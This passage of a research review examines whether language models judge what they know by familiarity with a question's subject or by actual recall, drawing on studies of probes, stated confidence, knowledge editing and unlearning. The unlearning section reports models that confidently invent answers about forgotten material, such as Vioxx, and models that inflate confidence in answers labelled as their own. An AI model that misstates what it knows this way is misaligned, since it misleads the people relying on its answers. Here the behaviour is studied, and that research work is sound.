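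The models did worst on questions about the United States, averaging 17 per cent against 23 to 25 per cent for the other six countries. This would fit the familiarity explanation if models recognise American subjects most readily. Shafiei and colleagues suggest another cause: the Claude model that drafted the questions knew more about the United States and could write more convincing falsehoods. There were only 100 questions per country, and the researchers did not measure the popularity of individual names.

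The study also can't show whether familiar names cause the errors, because it has no true questions about the same people and no false questions that take only one step. Without the true questions, a model's refusals could come from general caution. The models are old, and the BullshitBench results showed that newer ones are better at challenging nonsense. Newer models could still have trouble with falsehoods as specific as the wrong weight class.

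### Writing out the steps

Models combine facts much better when they can write down the intermediate step. Once a model has written "Hamlet's country is Denmark", the network can process the bridge entity, Denmark, as part of the text from the first layer. The model then only has to answer an ordinary question about the capital of Denmark. A model that said it could answer because the names looked familiar would now usually be right, so the combined question no longer distinguishes the two accounts.

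Astaraki and colleagues measured how reasoning affected accuracy when models had all the documents they needed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy from 56 to 78 per cent for GPT-4o and from 68 to 81 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Letting them search one step at a time raised it a little further, to 82 and 84 per cent respectively.

Reasoning doesn't prevent every failure. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found partly correct chains of reasoning even in large models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave Gemma 3 27B two documents per question, sometimes in different languages. For up to 18 per cent of the questions it got wrong, the model answered both parts correctly when asked them separately. Telling it to think step by step fixed only some of these failures. Supplying the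 two smaller questions helped much more, raising the average overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 7 to 40 per cent.

Conversely, Meng and colleagues also found that in some settings, the model got the first part wrong for up to a third of the combined questions it answered correctly. Testing the parts separately is therefore an imperfect way to find out whether a model can answer the whole question, even when it is given the documents.

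Asking for brief explanations did not help with false links. When Shafiei and colleagues had four of their models explain their answers briefly, Claude still declined to answer 46 per cent of the time, and Gemini's rate fell from 29 to 18 per cent. The example in their instructions explained an answer rather than questioning the premise, which may have encouraged the models to do the same. A model can explain each step towards an answer about a medal without checking whether the event took place.

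## Judging before and after trying to answer

Before trying to answer, a model judging whether it knows who supervised Angela Merkel's doctorate can use only the question. After an attempt, it can also use the name it produced. If early judgments rest on familiarity, they should improve after an attempt, especially on questions like this one, where familiarity is misleading. If they already reflect whether the model can retrieve the fact, an attempt should improve them little.

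In the earlier example of 100 questions, a model that judged by familiarity alone had an AUROC of 0.80 overall and 0.5 on questions with familiar subjects. If it recognised every error after making it, both figures would rise to 1.0, a gain of 0.2 overall and 0.5 on familiar subjects.

The two judgments also estimate different quantities, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER*. They write them as

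before: P(c = 1 | x)  after: P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ)

where c = 1 means that the answer is correct, x is the question, z is the model's written reasoning and ŷ is its answer. If a model gets a question right in 6 of 10 attempts, the best estimate before an attempt is 0.6, but the best estimate after it is 1 or 0. The later judgment can therefore be better even if the earlier one was perfect. Researchers can reduce this problem by making the model always choose its most probable next token, so that it gives the same answer each time.

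### Stated confidence before and after an answer

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, used this setting to test seven models on factual recall, logic and mathematics, with 1,800 samples per domain. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a problem, with instructions not to solve it. It then answered and estimated the chance that its answer was correct. The table gives the AUROC of these stated estimates.

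| Model | Facts, before | Facts, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 7B | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

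On factual questions, all seven models judged better after answering, but only by 0.04 to 0.08. These gains are about as large as the uncertainty in the individual scores, so the improvement across all seven models is better evidence than any single result. Calibration error on factual questions fell from 0.33 to 0.27 on average in the open models and hardly changed in the two commercial ones.

Kale reports the largest gains in mathematics. This holds for the commercial models on average, but almost all of their gain in mathematics comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the five open models, AUROC rose by about 0.05 on facts and 0.03 in mathematics. A gain in mathematics is also weak evidence about familiarity, because a model usually has to work out the solution to a new problem, and there may be no stored answer to detect before it does.

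The results on factual questions were in the predicted direction, but differences in prompt wording could explain some of the gain. The first prompt, unlike the second, told models to consider the complexity of the reasoning, the number of steps and possible failure modes, which helps little in judging whether they know who directed a film.

These averages also can't show whether the gain was largest where familiarity misled the models. One of the three factual datasets, PopQA, includes page views for every subject, so researchers could compare the gain on popular and obscure subjects. But Kale reports only averages over all the factual questions.

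### Translated and local questions

Kale's other paper, *Beyond Calibration* (2026), extends the comparison to Marathi, a language spoken mainly in western India. It describes tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles, in English and in Marathi translation. Its 12 English AUROCs match those in the first paper to two decimal places, even though the two papers describe different datasets and sample sizes, so the English results don't count as independent confirmation.

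The papers also differ on Claude's calibration error in logic, which falls from 0.34 to 0.27 after Claude answers in one paper and rises from 0.34 to 0.47 in the other. Both report that Claude's AUROC in logic falls from 0.77 to 0.70, so trying to answer can make a model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Translation into Marathi had little effect, changing calibration error by at most about 0.05. The models had much more trouble with 201 questions that native speakers wrote from local news. One question was which city the politician Bachchu Kadu was touring in 2023. A model could easily recognise his name without knowing the answer, so trying to answer first should help most on questions like this.

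| Model and questions | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, English trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, local Marathi | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, local Marathi | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Calibration error fell much more on the local questions than on English trivia. However, a model that was overconfident at first could achieve this by lowering its confidence in every answer, without detecting which ones were wrong. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose only slightly more on the local questions. With 201 questions, such a small difference could easily be due to chance. Kale also cautions that the local questions differ from the translated ones in ways other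 than how local they are.

An analysis of 200 wrong answers gives the prediction less support. Answers containing invented facts had an average confidence of 0.84 before the attempt and 0.76 after it, the highest of three kinds of error at both points. The change in confidence did not differ reliably between the three kinds, so attempting an answer did not especially expose the missing facts. But a fact counted as invented only if the model stated it confidently, and answers that hedged between alternatives went into another category, which probably explains some of the high confidence.

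### Predicting success from the question alone

Before a model answers, its activations may contain more information about whether it will succeed than its stated confidence does. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 2 7B's activations at the last token of each request. Across 15 kinds of task, including question answering and translation, the probes predicted whether the response would be faithful with an average accuracy of 84 per cent. When asked directly, the model almost always claimed that it could respond accurately.

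Another of their probes comes closer to testing familiarity. It distinguished requests about BBC news from 2020, which the model had probably seen in training, from requests about news from 2024, which the model could not have seen. The probe was right 80 per cent of the time, although names and events typical of each year may have helped it.

Probes trained on one task often failed on another. A probe trained on translation was right about 74 per cent of the time on new translation tasks but only 37.5 per cent of the time on question answering. Ji and colleagues also found that activations from Mistral 7B predicted Llama's failures on question answering almost as well as Llama's own activations did (81.0 against 82.6 per cent). Much of the signal may therefore come from the question itself.

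For their later probes, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a very simple method. They averaged a model's activations separately for questions it got right and questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the averages as the direction w. The score for a new question is

s = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where h is the activations at the end of the question and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. They trained the probes on TriviaQA and compared them with the models' stated confidence and with a classifier that used only the question's text. The table gives the range of AUROCs across six models.

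| Questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

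On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier beat the probe in five of the six models. The probe did better on other factual questions, where the text classifier's performance dropped sharply.

Familiarity could explain much of this pattern, since a model will recognise some people and cities far better than others. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring right answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the wrong answers with a very high score gave the birth year of A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, as 1892 instead of 1882. Familiarity is less useful for questions about Olympic medals, which combine countries, sports and years that a model has probably seen many times. The probes did worse on these questions than on the other factual ones in every model except Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 0.77.

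Probes trained on trivia performed close to chance on mathematical word problems. A problem about how many clips Natalia sold is no easier when the model recognises her name. But probes trained on word problems predicted success on other word problems reasonably well, so the activations must contain some useful information about these problems. That information differs from what a probe learns from trivia.

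Long reasoning also makes success harder for question-only probes to predict, because success then depends partly on steps the model has not yet taken. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, the non-linear probe was better than the linear one at predicting success or failure, but worse at predicting the share of attempts that would succeed.

### Judging an answer already given

Kadavath and colleagues studied both P(IK), the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, and *P(True)*, the probability that a proposed answer is correct. To measure P(True), researchers show the model a question with an answer and ask whether the answer is true. P(IK) is not tied to one proposed answer, so it has to cover any answer the model might give.

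Familiarity can influence both P(IK) and P(True). If a model is asked who Merkel's supervisor was, P(IK) might be high because she is famous. If the model then proposes her husband, Joachim Sauer, P(True) might be high because the two names often appear together and he is a chemist. A judgment based on these associations could still be more accurate than one based on Merkel's name alone, since correct answers tend to appear near the subject more often than wrong ones. An improvement after answering therefore doesn't prove that the model has checked the fact. Ni and colleagues found that, for films and songs, the probability a model gives to its own answer tends to rise with co-occurrence even when the answer is wrong.

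A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on whose answer the prompt says it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. Only one option can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100 per cent. The totals averaged about 135 to 243 per cent, depending on the method, when the prompt presented the answer as the user's, and about 198 to 315 per cent when it presented the answer as the model's own. Calling an answer the model's own raised confidence without adding any information about whether it was correct. The text of an answer could have a similar effect, for instance if it is fluent or includes a plausible explanation.

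*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 100 trivia questions once, then estimated P(True) for those answers in a separate request, so that the answers stayed the same between judgments. When the researchers checked the apparent errors by hand, they found that automatic marking had wrongly rejected four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Claude's. They also dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries. This left 9 of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and 8 of Claude's 12, too few to compare methods of measuring confidence precisely.

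Such marking errors also lower the AUROC of good judgments. Suppose DeepSeek had been equally confident in all its right answers, including the disputed one, and less confident in its nine wrong answers. Under the original marking, its AUROC would have been (9 + ½ × 5) / 14 = 0.82, even though its judgments were perfect. Kale marked factual answers by automatic matching and didn't report a similar check, so the scores before and after answering may both be too low, and the true gain could be larger than measured.

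### Judging partway through the reasoning

Fu and colleagues measured how a model's judgment changes as it sees more of a solution. They had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to 440 mathematics problems, then gave it each problem with a growing share of its own solution and asked whether it could solve the problem correctly. The last column shows how much higher the average score J was for correct solutions than for incorrect ones.

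| Share of the solution shown | AUROC | Difference in average J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| One quarter | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Three quarters | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.32 |

More than half of the rise in AUROC came with the last quarter of the solution. That part would normally contain the final answer, so the judgment in the last row is close to P(True). A model can also detect confusion or contradictions in a finished solution, which it cannot do from the question alone.

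The paper doesn't specify what J is meant to predict when it reports the AUROC for this experiment. In a similar experiment in the main text, the AUROC measures how well J predicts the model's own final "yes" or "no", so it could rise even if that final judgment were wrong. The difference in average J is easier to interpret because it compares correct and incorrect solutions, and it also grew at every step.

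Fu and colleagues had trained this version of Qwen2.5 to judge what it can answer, and they did not run the same test on the original model, so they don't claim that their training caused the sensitivity to reasoning. The problems also required calculation, so the rise from 0.60 to 0.91 is weak evidence of how much an attempt would help with a question about Merkel, where the model either recalls the name or doesn't.

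### When retrieval happens

All these comparisons assume that a judgment made before the model writes anything is also made before it tries to answer. But in Geva and colleagues' account of factual recall, attention extracts the requested fact at the last token of the prompt. A model given "Beats Music is owned by" has therefore retrieved "Apple" before it writes a word, and a probe on its late layers could detect that retrieval.

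This makes the size of the gain hard to interpret. A small gain could mean that the first judgment already drew on the retrieved answer, or that familiarity still dominates the second. A large gain could mean that the first judgment relied on familiarity, or that the written answer supplied new reasons for confidence. The wording of the prompt also matters. If the prompt asks "Can you answer this correctly?", the next token is "yes" or "no", and the network may or may not retrieve the fact to choose between them.

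Two results suggest that a probe can get most of its information before the answer is available, as the subject and association versions of the familiarity explanation would predict. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their probes improved little after about the middle layer. *Relation Before Entity* found that the specific answer begins to control a model's output only in the late layers.

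Other results point to later layers. In Llama 2 7B, Ji and colleagues got the best predictions from the deepest layers. Fu and colleagues located the signal behind Qwen2.5's yes-or-no judgments about two-thirds of the way through the network, so at least some retrieval could happen before that point. These studies used different models and prompts, so their layers are not directly comparable. A better test would be to find the layer at which the answer first becomes readable in a single model and check whether judgments improve there.

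In the second half of the distillation study, Kale first trained a probe to predict correctness from the activations after an answer, then used its predictions as training targets for a second probe that could read only the activations from before the answer. On factual questions, averaged over the five open models, an ordinary probe scored 0.696 using activations from before the answer and 0.756 using those from after it. The second probe scored 0.731.

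That probe had no access to anything that emerged while the model was answering, so its extra 0.035 must come from earlier information that the ordinary probe missed. More than half of the apparent benefit of answering was therefore available beforehand. The ordinary probe may have missed this information because a label of right or wrong gives a probe less to learn from than a graded prediction does.

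Even the ordinary probe, applied before the models answered, scored higher than the confidence they stated afterward (0.70 against 0.66). So the lack of an answer can't be the only reason their early statements were weak. Those statements also didn't reflect information already present in the models' activations. That information could concern how familiar the subject is or which kinds of question the model usually gets right, as well as whether it can retrieve the fact.

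## Changing knowledge and familiarity separately

Familiarity and retrievability usually rise and fall together, but an experiment can separate them by changing one and holding the other fixed. Suppose researchers teach a model the name of Angela Merkel's doctoral supervisor. Merkel's name was already familiar, so a judgment based on familiarity should stay the same, while one based on retrievability should rise. If they instead remove the model's knowledge of which language is Merkel's mother tongue, only the judgment based on retrievability should fall. If they train the model on text that often names an obscure person but never gives her birthplace, only the judgment based on familiarity should rise.

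Brzezinka's test on Gemma-4 used steering, which changes the internal signal directly. Other experiments change what a model has learned or what it reads before a question, which is closer to how knowledge and familiarity change in practice.

### Teaching a model new facts

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on factual questions and their answers, then checked how well J, their yes-or-no score, predicted whether each model was right. Accuracy rose in all seven models, but J's AUROC fell in six.

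AUROC shows only how well J ranks questions, so it doesn't reveal whether models judged that they knew more after learning more. The reported error rates make it possible to estimate this. If a J above 0.5 counts as "I can answer", then

share judged answerable = (1 − accuracy) × illusion rate + accuracy × (1 − omission rate)

The third column of the table is calculated this way from rounded figures.

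| Model | Accuracy | Share judged answerable | AUROC of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 25% → 1% | 0.519 → 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 58% → 63% | 0.529 → 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 17% → 16% | 0.739 → 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 66% → 51% | 0.724 → 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 70% → 78% | 0.762 → 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 82% → 87% | 0.819 → 0.793 |
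| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 83% → 74% | 0.672 → 0.634 |

In three models, the share of questions judged answerable rose by about as much as accuracy. The share fell in the other four. Training taught these models more answers and probably also made the names in the questions more familiar, so the share should have risen whether they judged by knowledge or by familiarity.

A simpler explanation is that training on answers disturbs how a model replies to yes-or-no questions. The direction of the change isn't stable within one model. In a separate run with 5,000 trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B came to judge almost every question answerable, and its AUROC on new questions fell from 0.688 to 0.519. Three further runs with a larger batch size averaged 0.627. Fine-tuning on facts can weaken the link between judgment and knowledge, but these results don't show that the judgments come to depend on familiarity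 instead.

### Editing individual facts

Knowledge editing is a more targeted intervention. Fu and colleagues edited 200 facts in one batch using MEMIT, which calculates a change to the weights of a few MLP layers so that a model gives new answers to chosen questions. Accuracy on these facts rose from 0.035 to 0.640, while the AUROC of J fell from 0.594 to 0.553.

The fall in AUROC means little, because the model answered only seven of the 200 questions correctly before the edit (an accuracy of 0.035), which gives the earlier AUROC a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly 0.22. The AUROC after the edit is more informative, because the model then answered 128 questions correctly and 72 incorrectly. A judgment based on retrievability should have separated the edits that worked from those that failed, but J barely did.

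However, the average J could still have risen after the edit. If J had risen from 0.2 to 0.8 on every edited question, it would have reflected the model's added knowledge, but the AUROC would not have changed. Fu and colleagues don't report the average J for these questions. MEMIT may also change familiarity, since it edits MLP weights, and MLPs supply much of the information that a network collects at a subject's name.

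Editing a fact about a famous person leaves the person familiar to the model. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) edited ten models to give false answers, for example that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. They compared the models' accuracy on the new answers with the probability the models gave those answers. With the two editing methods that worked reliably, accuracy on reworded questions usually rose by more than the probability, leaving the models less confident than their accuracy justified. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds as soon as the new answer outranks the others, even if its probability is still modest. The study measured confidence in an answer rather than a judgment made before answering, but it also shows that a change in what a model can answer need not change its confidence equally.

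Editing can also damage judgments about unedited facts. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with a light form of fine-tuning. The model's score on a general knowledge test did not change. Anand then gave the model passages that agreed or conflicted with facts it remembered, and measured how well its confidence separated right from wrong decisions about whether to follow the passage or its memory. The error measure rose by 0.107, compared with 0.005 after random weight changes of the same size. A poorer AUROC after an update may therefore reflect general damage to how a model chooses between options. This damage seems to have been small in the MEMIT test, where AUROC on 1,000 unedited questions fell only from 0.726 to 0.709.

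### Changing the words before a question

Fu and colleagues also changed the model's input without changing its knowledge. They put words or sentences before each of 1,460 trivia questions, leaving out any text that contained the right answer. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to judge what it can answer.

| Text before the question | Average J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
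| None | 0.599 | 0.408 |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 0.424 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 0.436 |
| Related words | 0.674 | 0.478 |
| True related sentences | 0.677 | 0.510 |
| False related sentences | 0.772 | 0.397 |

The questions were the same in every row, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results. Unrelated words cut J by more than two-thirds while accuracy rose slightly. False but related sentences raised J by 0.173 and lowered accuracy by 0.011. True related sentences raised accuracy by 0.102 but raised J less than half as much as the false ones did. J therefore depends on more than whether the model can produce the right answer.

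The results resemble Reder and Ritter's finding that people's feeling of knowing depends on how familiar the parts of a problem are. But the question still contained the same name after the unrelated words, so if J depended on familiarity with the subject, we wouldn't expect it to fall much unless those words also weakened the model's recognition of the name.

Unrelated text may distract the model. If it distracted the model from the question altogether, accuracy should have fallen too, but it could have disrupted only the judgment. The model may also have taken "Can you answer this question correctly?" to mean "Does the text above contain the answer?" *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which a model was told to answer only from the passages provided. With three true but off-topic passages, it declined all 147 times. With neither the passages nor that instruction, it answered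 83.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Fu and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that their model kept using what it remembered when it answered, but it may still have treated the irrelevant text as a sign that it lacked the answer when it judged whether it could answer.

The increase from false sentences is harder to attribute to distraction. These sentences may have made the topic more familiar or brought a wrong answer to mind. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that misleading text can turn a model's right answers into wrong ones that it gives with high certainty. If the false sentences did bring a wrong answer to mind, J would reflect how readily an answer comes up, as in Koriat's account of people, rather than recognition of the subject.

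All these results come from one model with seven billion parameters. As with the partly shown solutions, Fu and colleagues did not test the model before its judgment training, when it may already have been sensitive to nearby text.

### Consistent wrong answers

In another analysis, Fu and colleagues held accuracy at zero. They sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions for which all 16 were wrong. J averaged 0.413 when the most common wrong answer made up no more than a fifth of the answers to a question, and 0.808 when it made up more than four-fifths.

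J averaged about 0.45 across all 1,149 questions, although the model had answered none of them correctly. The rise in J therefore can't come from retrieving the fact successfully. It does fit Koriat's account, since a model that always names Joachim Sauer as Merkel's supervisor could be more confident than one that names a different chemist each time.

The relationship was fairly weak (rank correlation 0.24), and only 31 questions were in the most consistent group. Those questions are also the most likely to be mismarked, because an answer that a model gives every time may be correct but missing from the answer key. Familiar subjects might produce both a higher J and more consistent errors, but the analysis did not measure the subjects' popularity or familiarity.

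### Training the judgment to follow the knowledge

Fu and colleagues restored the link between judgment and knowledge in two steps. First, they taught Qwen2.5-7B new facts by taking responses the model had written, correcting only the part containing a wrong answer, and training the model on that part alone. For example, if the model wrote that the author of *Pride and Prejudice* was probably Charlotte Brontë, they would replace only the name. This kept accuracy on new questions at 0.679, close to the original 0.672, but AUROC still fell from 0.688 to 0.603.

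They had saved copies of the model at several points during this training. In the second step, they trained one set of additional weights to judge what each copy could answer. An early copy might fail to name the author and a later one succeed, so the same question would be labeled "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. The topic or wording of a question can't predict both labels, so this training favors judgments that depend on the current state of the model. AUROC on new questions rose to 0.770, and averaged 0.777 over four runs. Accuracy was almost the same as before this second step (0.699), so the improvement came mainly from better judgments.

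This is good evidence that a model's state contains usable information about what it can answer, and that ordinary factual training leaves some of it unused. But it doesn't show whether that information concerns familiarity or retrievability. The later copies had both seen more of the training questions and learned more answers, so a signal of how familiar a question had become could also predict the changing labels. The 0.770 comes from new questions, on which the model's knowledge changed little, so it doesn't directly test whether J follows a newly learned fact. The tests with added text also used a judgment-trained Qwen2.5-7B, so such training can leave a model's judgments vulnerable to false but related sentences.

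The restored link also weakens as the model learns more. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a model on three batches of facts, one after another. When they trained the judgment after the first batch and then left it unchanged, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 by the third. The share of wrong answers predicted to be right rose from 46 to 75 per cent. When they retrained the judgment after each batch, AUROC stayed near 0.80 and that share fell to about 20 per cent.

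Not every model benefited from judgment training. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 stayed at an AUROC of 0.500 after training on facts, on judgments, or on both in turn. A score of exactly 0.500 suggests that the models gave every question nearly the same J. The training may have failed for a technical reason, so this isn't strong evidence that Llama 2 contains no information about what it can answer.

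### Removing a fact while the subject stays familiar

The reverse test is to remove a fact from a model that still recognises its subject. Research on *unlearning*, which tries to remove chosen information from a trained model, comes close to this test. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) defines the task in terms of single facts, such as the birthplace of Wilhelm Wattenbach, and counts a fact as removed if the model is as uncertain about the answer as one never trained on the fact. But it also treats refusal as a sign that unlearning has worked, because it assumes that a good chat model refuses when it has no answer. If models judge by familiarity, that assumption fails for subjects they still recognise.

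Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested whether models acknowledge what they have forgotten. One method, RMU, pushes a model's activations for the targeted material towards a random direction. It removed knowledge of hazardous biology well, but the model refused only 1.36 per cent of questions about the forgotten material, compared with 1.85 per cent before. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, a model treated with RMU made up a description.

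The model therefore lost knowledge without refusing more often. But it had hardly ever refused before, so, like the Qwen3 models that described invented people, it may have lacked any working link between an internal signal that it doesn't have the answer and refusal. RMU also targets a whole topic and scrambles the activations associated with it. Nobody checked whether the name "Vioxx" was still familiar to the model afterwards.

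After using RMU, Gu and colleagues taught the model to say "I don't know", which raised refusals to 63.4 per cent. When they asked again, the model repeated its refusal on only 26.2 per cent of all the questions. Training the model's activations to resemble those typical of refusing made its refusals more consistent. It then refused 60.9 per cent of questions the first time and 45.4 per cent both times. When the same training followed another unlearning method, the figures were 64.3 and 63.0 per cent. Models that had lost the target knowledge differed greatly in how firmly they refused, depending on their training.

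Refusals can also hide knowledge that a model still has. One model that Gu and colleagues had trained to say "I don't know" still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material. Other models that chose an "I don't know" option were mostly choosing its position on the list. They chose it about as often when the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California." When the researchers shuffled the options, the models chose "I don't know" about 20 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five.

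A few examples come closer to removing one fact about a recognised subject. *Confess What You Know* (2026) describes attempts to make a Llama 2 model forget one personal detail about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author it had learned about in training. After one version of the procedure, the model made up a different detail, and after the full version it expressed uncertainty. Several other methods left the original detail intact. The subject and the fact were the same throughout, so familiarity with the author can't explain why the model made up an answer in one case and expressed uncertainty in the other, unless the procedures changed how well it recognised her name, which is possible. The example also covers only one question.

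*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a similar mixture when researchers suppressed facts by changing activations while the model ran. One question was about a person whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. A three-billion-parameter model wrongly described the mother as a florist and the father as a chef, while an eight-billion-parameter model still answered correctly. In other cases, models acknowledged the person but gave no facts. We would expect that last response if a model recognised the subject and registered that the details were missing, but suppressing activations could also produce vague answers directly.

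Invented answers after unlearning are hard to interpret without further controls. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models that never learned a fact may also invent an answer. A proper test would therefore need two controls, a model trained on everything except the target fact and a model that had never seen the subject. Some unlearning methods also train a model to give false substitutes, and *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that this makes models invent answers to unrelated questions more often. Answers from such a model would show little about whether it still recognised the subject.

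Some developers treat forgetting and refusal as separate goals. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) proposes one training signal that suppresses the answer and another that teaches selective refusal, for models that handle both images and text. A model trained this way may refuse appropriately, but because refusal was trained directly, we can't tell from its refusals whether losing a fact is enough to make the model judge that it doesn't know the answer.

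### Naming a subject without giving the fact

Researchers could also make a subject more familiar without supplying the answer, most easily by putting text about it in the prompt. *RefusalBench* (2025) has suitable passages, including some that mention a company's acquisition but leave out what it acquired. Researchers could ask the model for a fact it doesn't know, with and without such a passage, and see whether J is higher with the passage.

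*Sufficient Context* (2024) suggests that any relevant-looking text may raise a model's confidence. When models received retrieved passages, GPT-4o's abstention rate fell from 34.4 to 31.2 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100 to 18.6 per cent. When the passages did not contain enough information, the models often gave wrong answers rather than abstaining. But some passages did help the models answer, so part of the fall in abstention was justified. Gemini also abstained on every question when it had no passages, which suggests that it was following its instructions rather than judging each question. Newer models may respond differently.

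Text in a prompt is still a limited substitute for familiarity gained in training, because the model can search the text for an answer. A better experiment would vary how often a model sees a name during training. No published study appears to have done this and then measured the model's judgments of whether it knows an answer. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) has suitable materials for such an experiment. It trains models on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six independent facts, including birthplace, university and employer.

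Researchers could give some of these people one biography and others a hundred, and omit the birthplace from all of them. If J for the question "Where was this person born?" rose with the number of biographies, familiarity would be causing the increase, since the model would have no birthplace to retrieve. To test the association version of the explanation, they could add sentences such as "She often visited the town where she was born," which connect the person with a birthplace without naming it. A third group could have only a few biographies each, all stating the birthplace. If the model could recall the birthplace but gave a low J, its judgment would be failing to detect knowledge about someone whose name rarely appeared in its training data.

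## What is left once popularity is controlled for

Retraining a model to separate knowledge from familiarity takes a lot of work. Most researchers leave the model as it is and try to remove the effect of popularity from its judgments, either with statistics or by comparing the judgments with predictions from a predictor that has no access to the model.

Researchers need such controls because a predictor can score well overall without telling right answers from wrong ones among equally familiar subjects. In the earlier example, a predictor that used only whether a subject was familiar scored 0.80 overall but 0.50 on familiar subjects alone. A predictor that used only fame would get the same scores if a model answered 80 of 100 questions about famous subjects correctly and 20 of 100 about obscure ones. The table breaks down the 0.80 by pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

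| Subject of the right answer | Subject of the wrong answer | Share of pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Obscure | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1 |
| Famous | Famous | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | ½ |
| Obscure | Obscure | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | ½ |
| Obscure | Famous | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 |

Now suppose a better predictor still ranks all famous subjects above all obscure ones, but can also distinguish right from wrong answers within each group, with an AUROC of a. Its overall score is

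AUROC = 0.64 + 0.32a

If a is 0.70, the overall score is 0.864, which happens to match P(IK)'s score on trivia. A gain of 0.20 within the groups adds only 0.064 to the overall score. A high overall score can therefore come mostly from fame, and a predictor that only slightly outscores one based on fame alone can still have a fair amount of ability within groups.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

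Seo and colleagues measured how well a predictor can do without any information about the model. They used sBERT, a text encoder that turns a question into a list of numbers and, with 22.7 million parameters, is far too small to store many facts. They trained a classifier on its output to predict which questions Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six sets of questions.

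Some of that success comes from flaws in the questions. ParaRel, the set with the highest score, has questions about facts such as a person's field of work. Its answer key lists only "physics" for Daniel Bernoulli, who was also a mathematician, so a classifier can learn that answers to this kind of question often count as wrong. Llama's success rate on ParaRel varied greatly between topics, and was close to zero or 100 per cent for some. In other sets, the form of the question helps the classifier, because a model that guesses between two options will be right about half the time.

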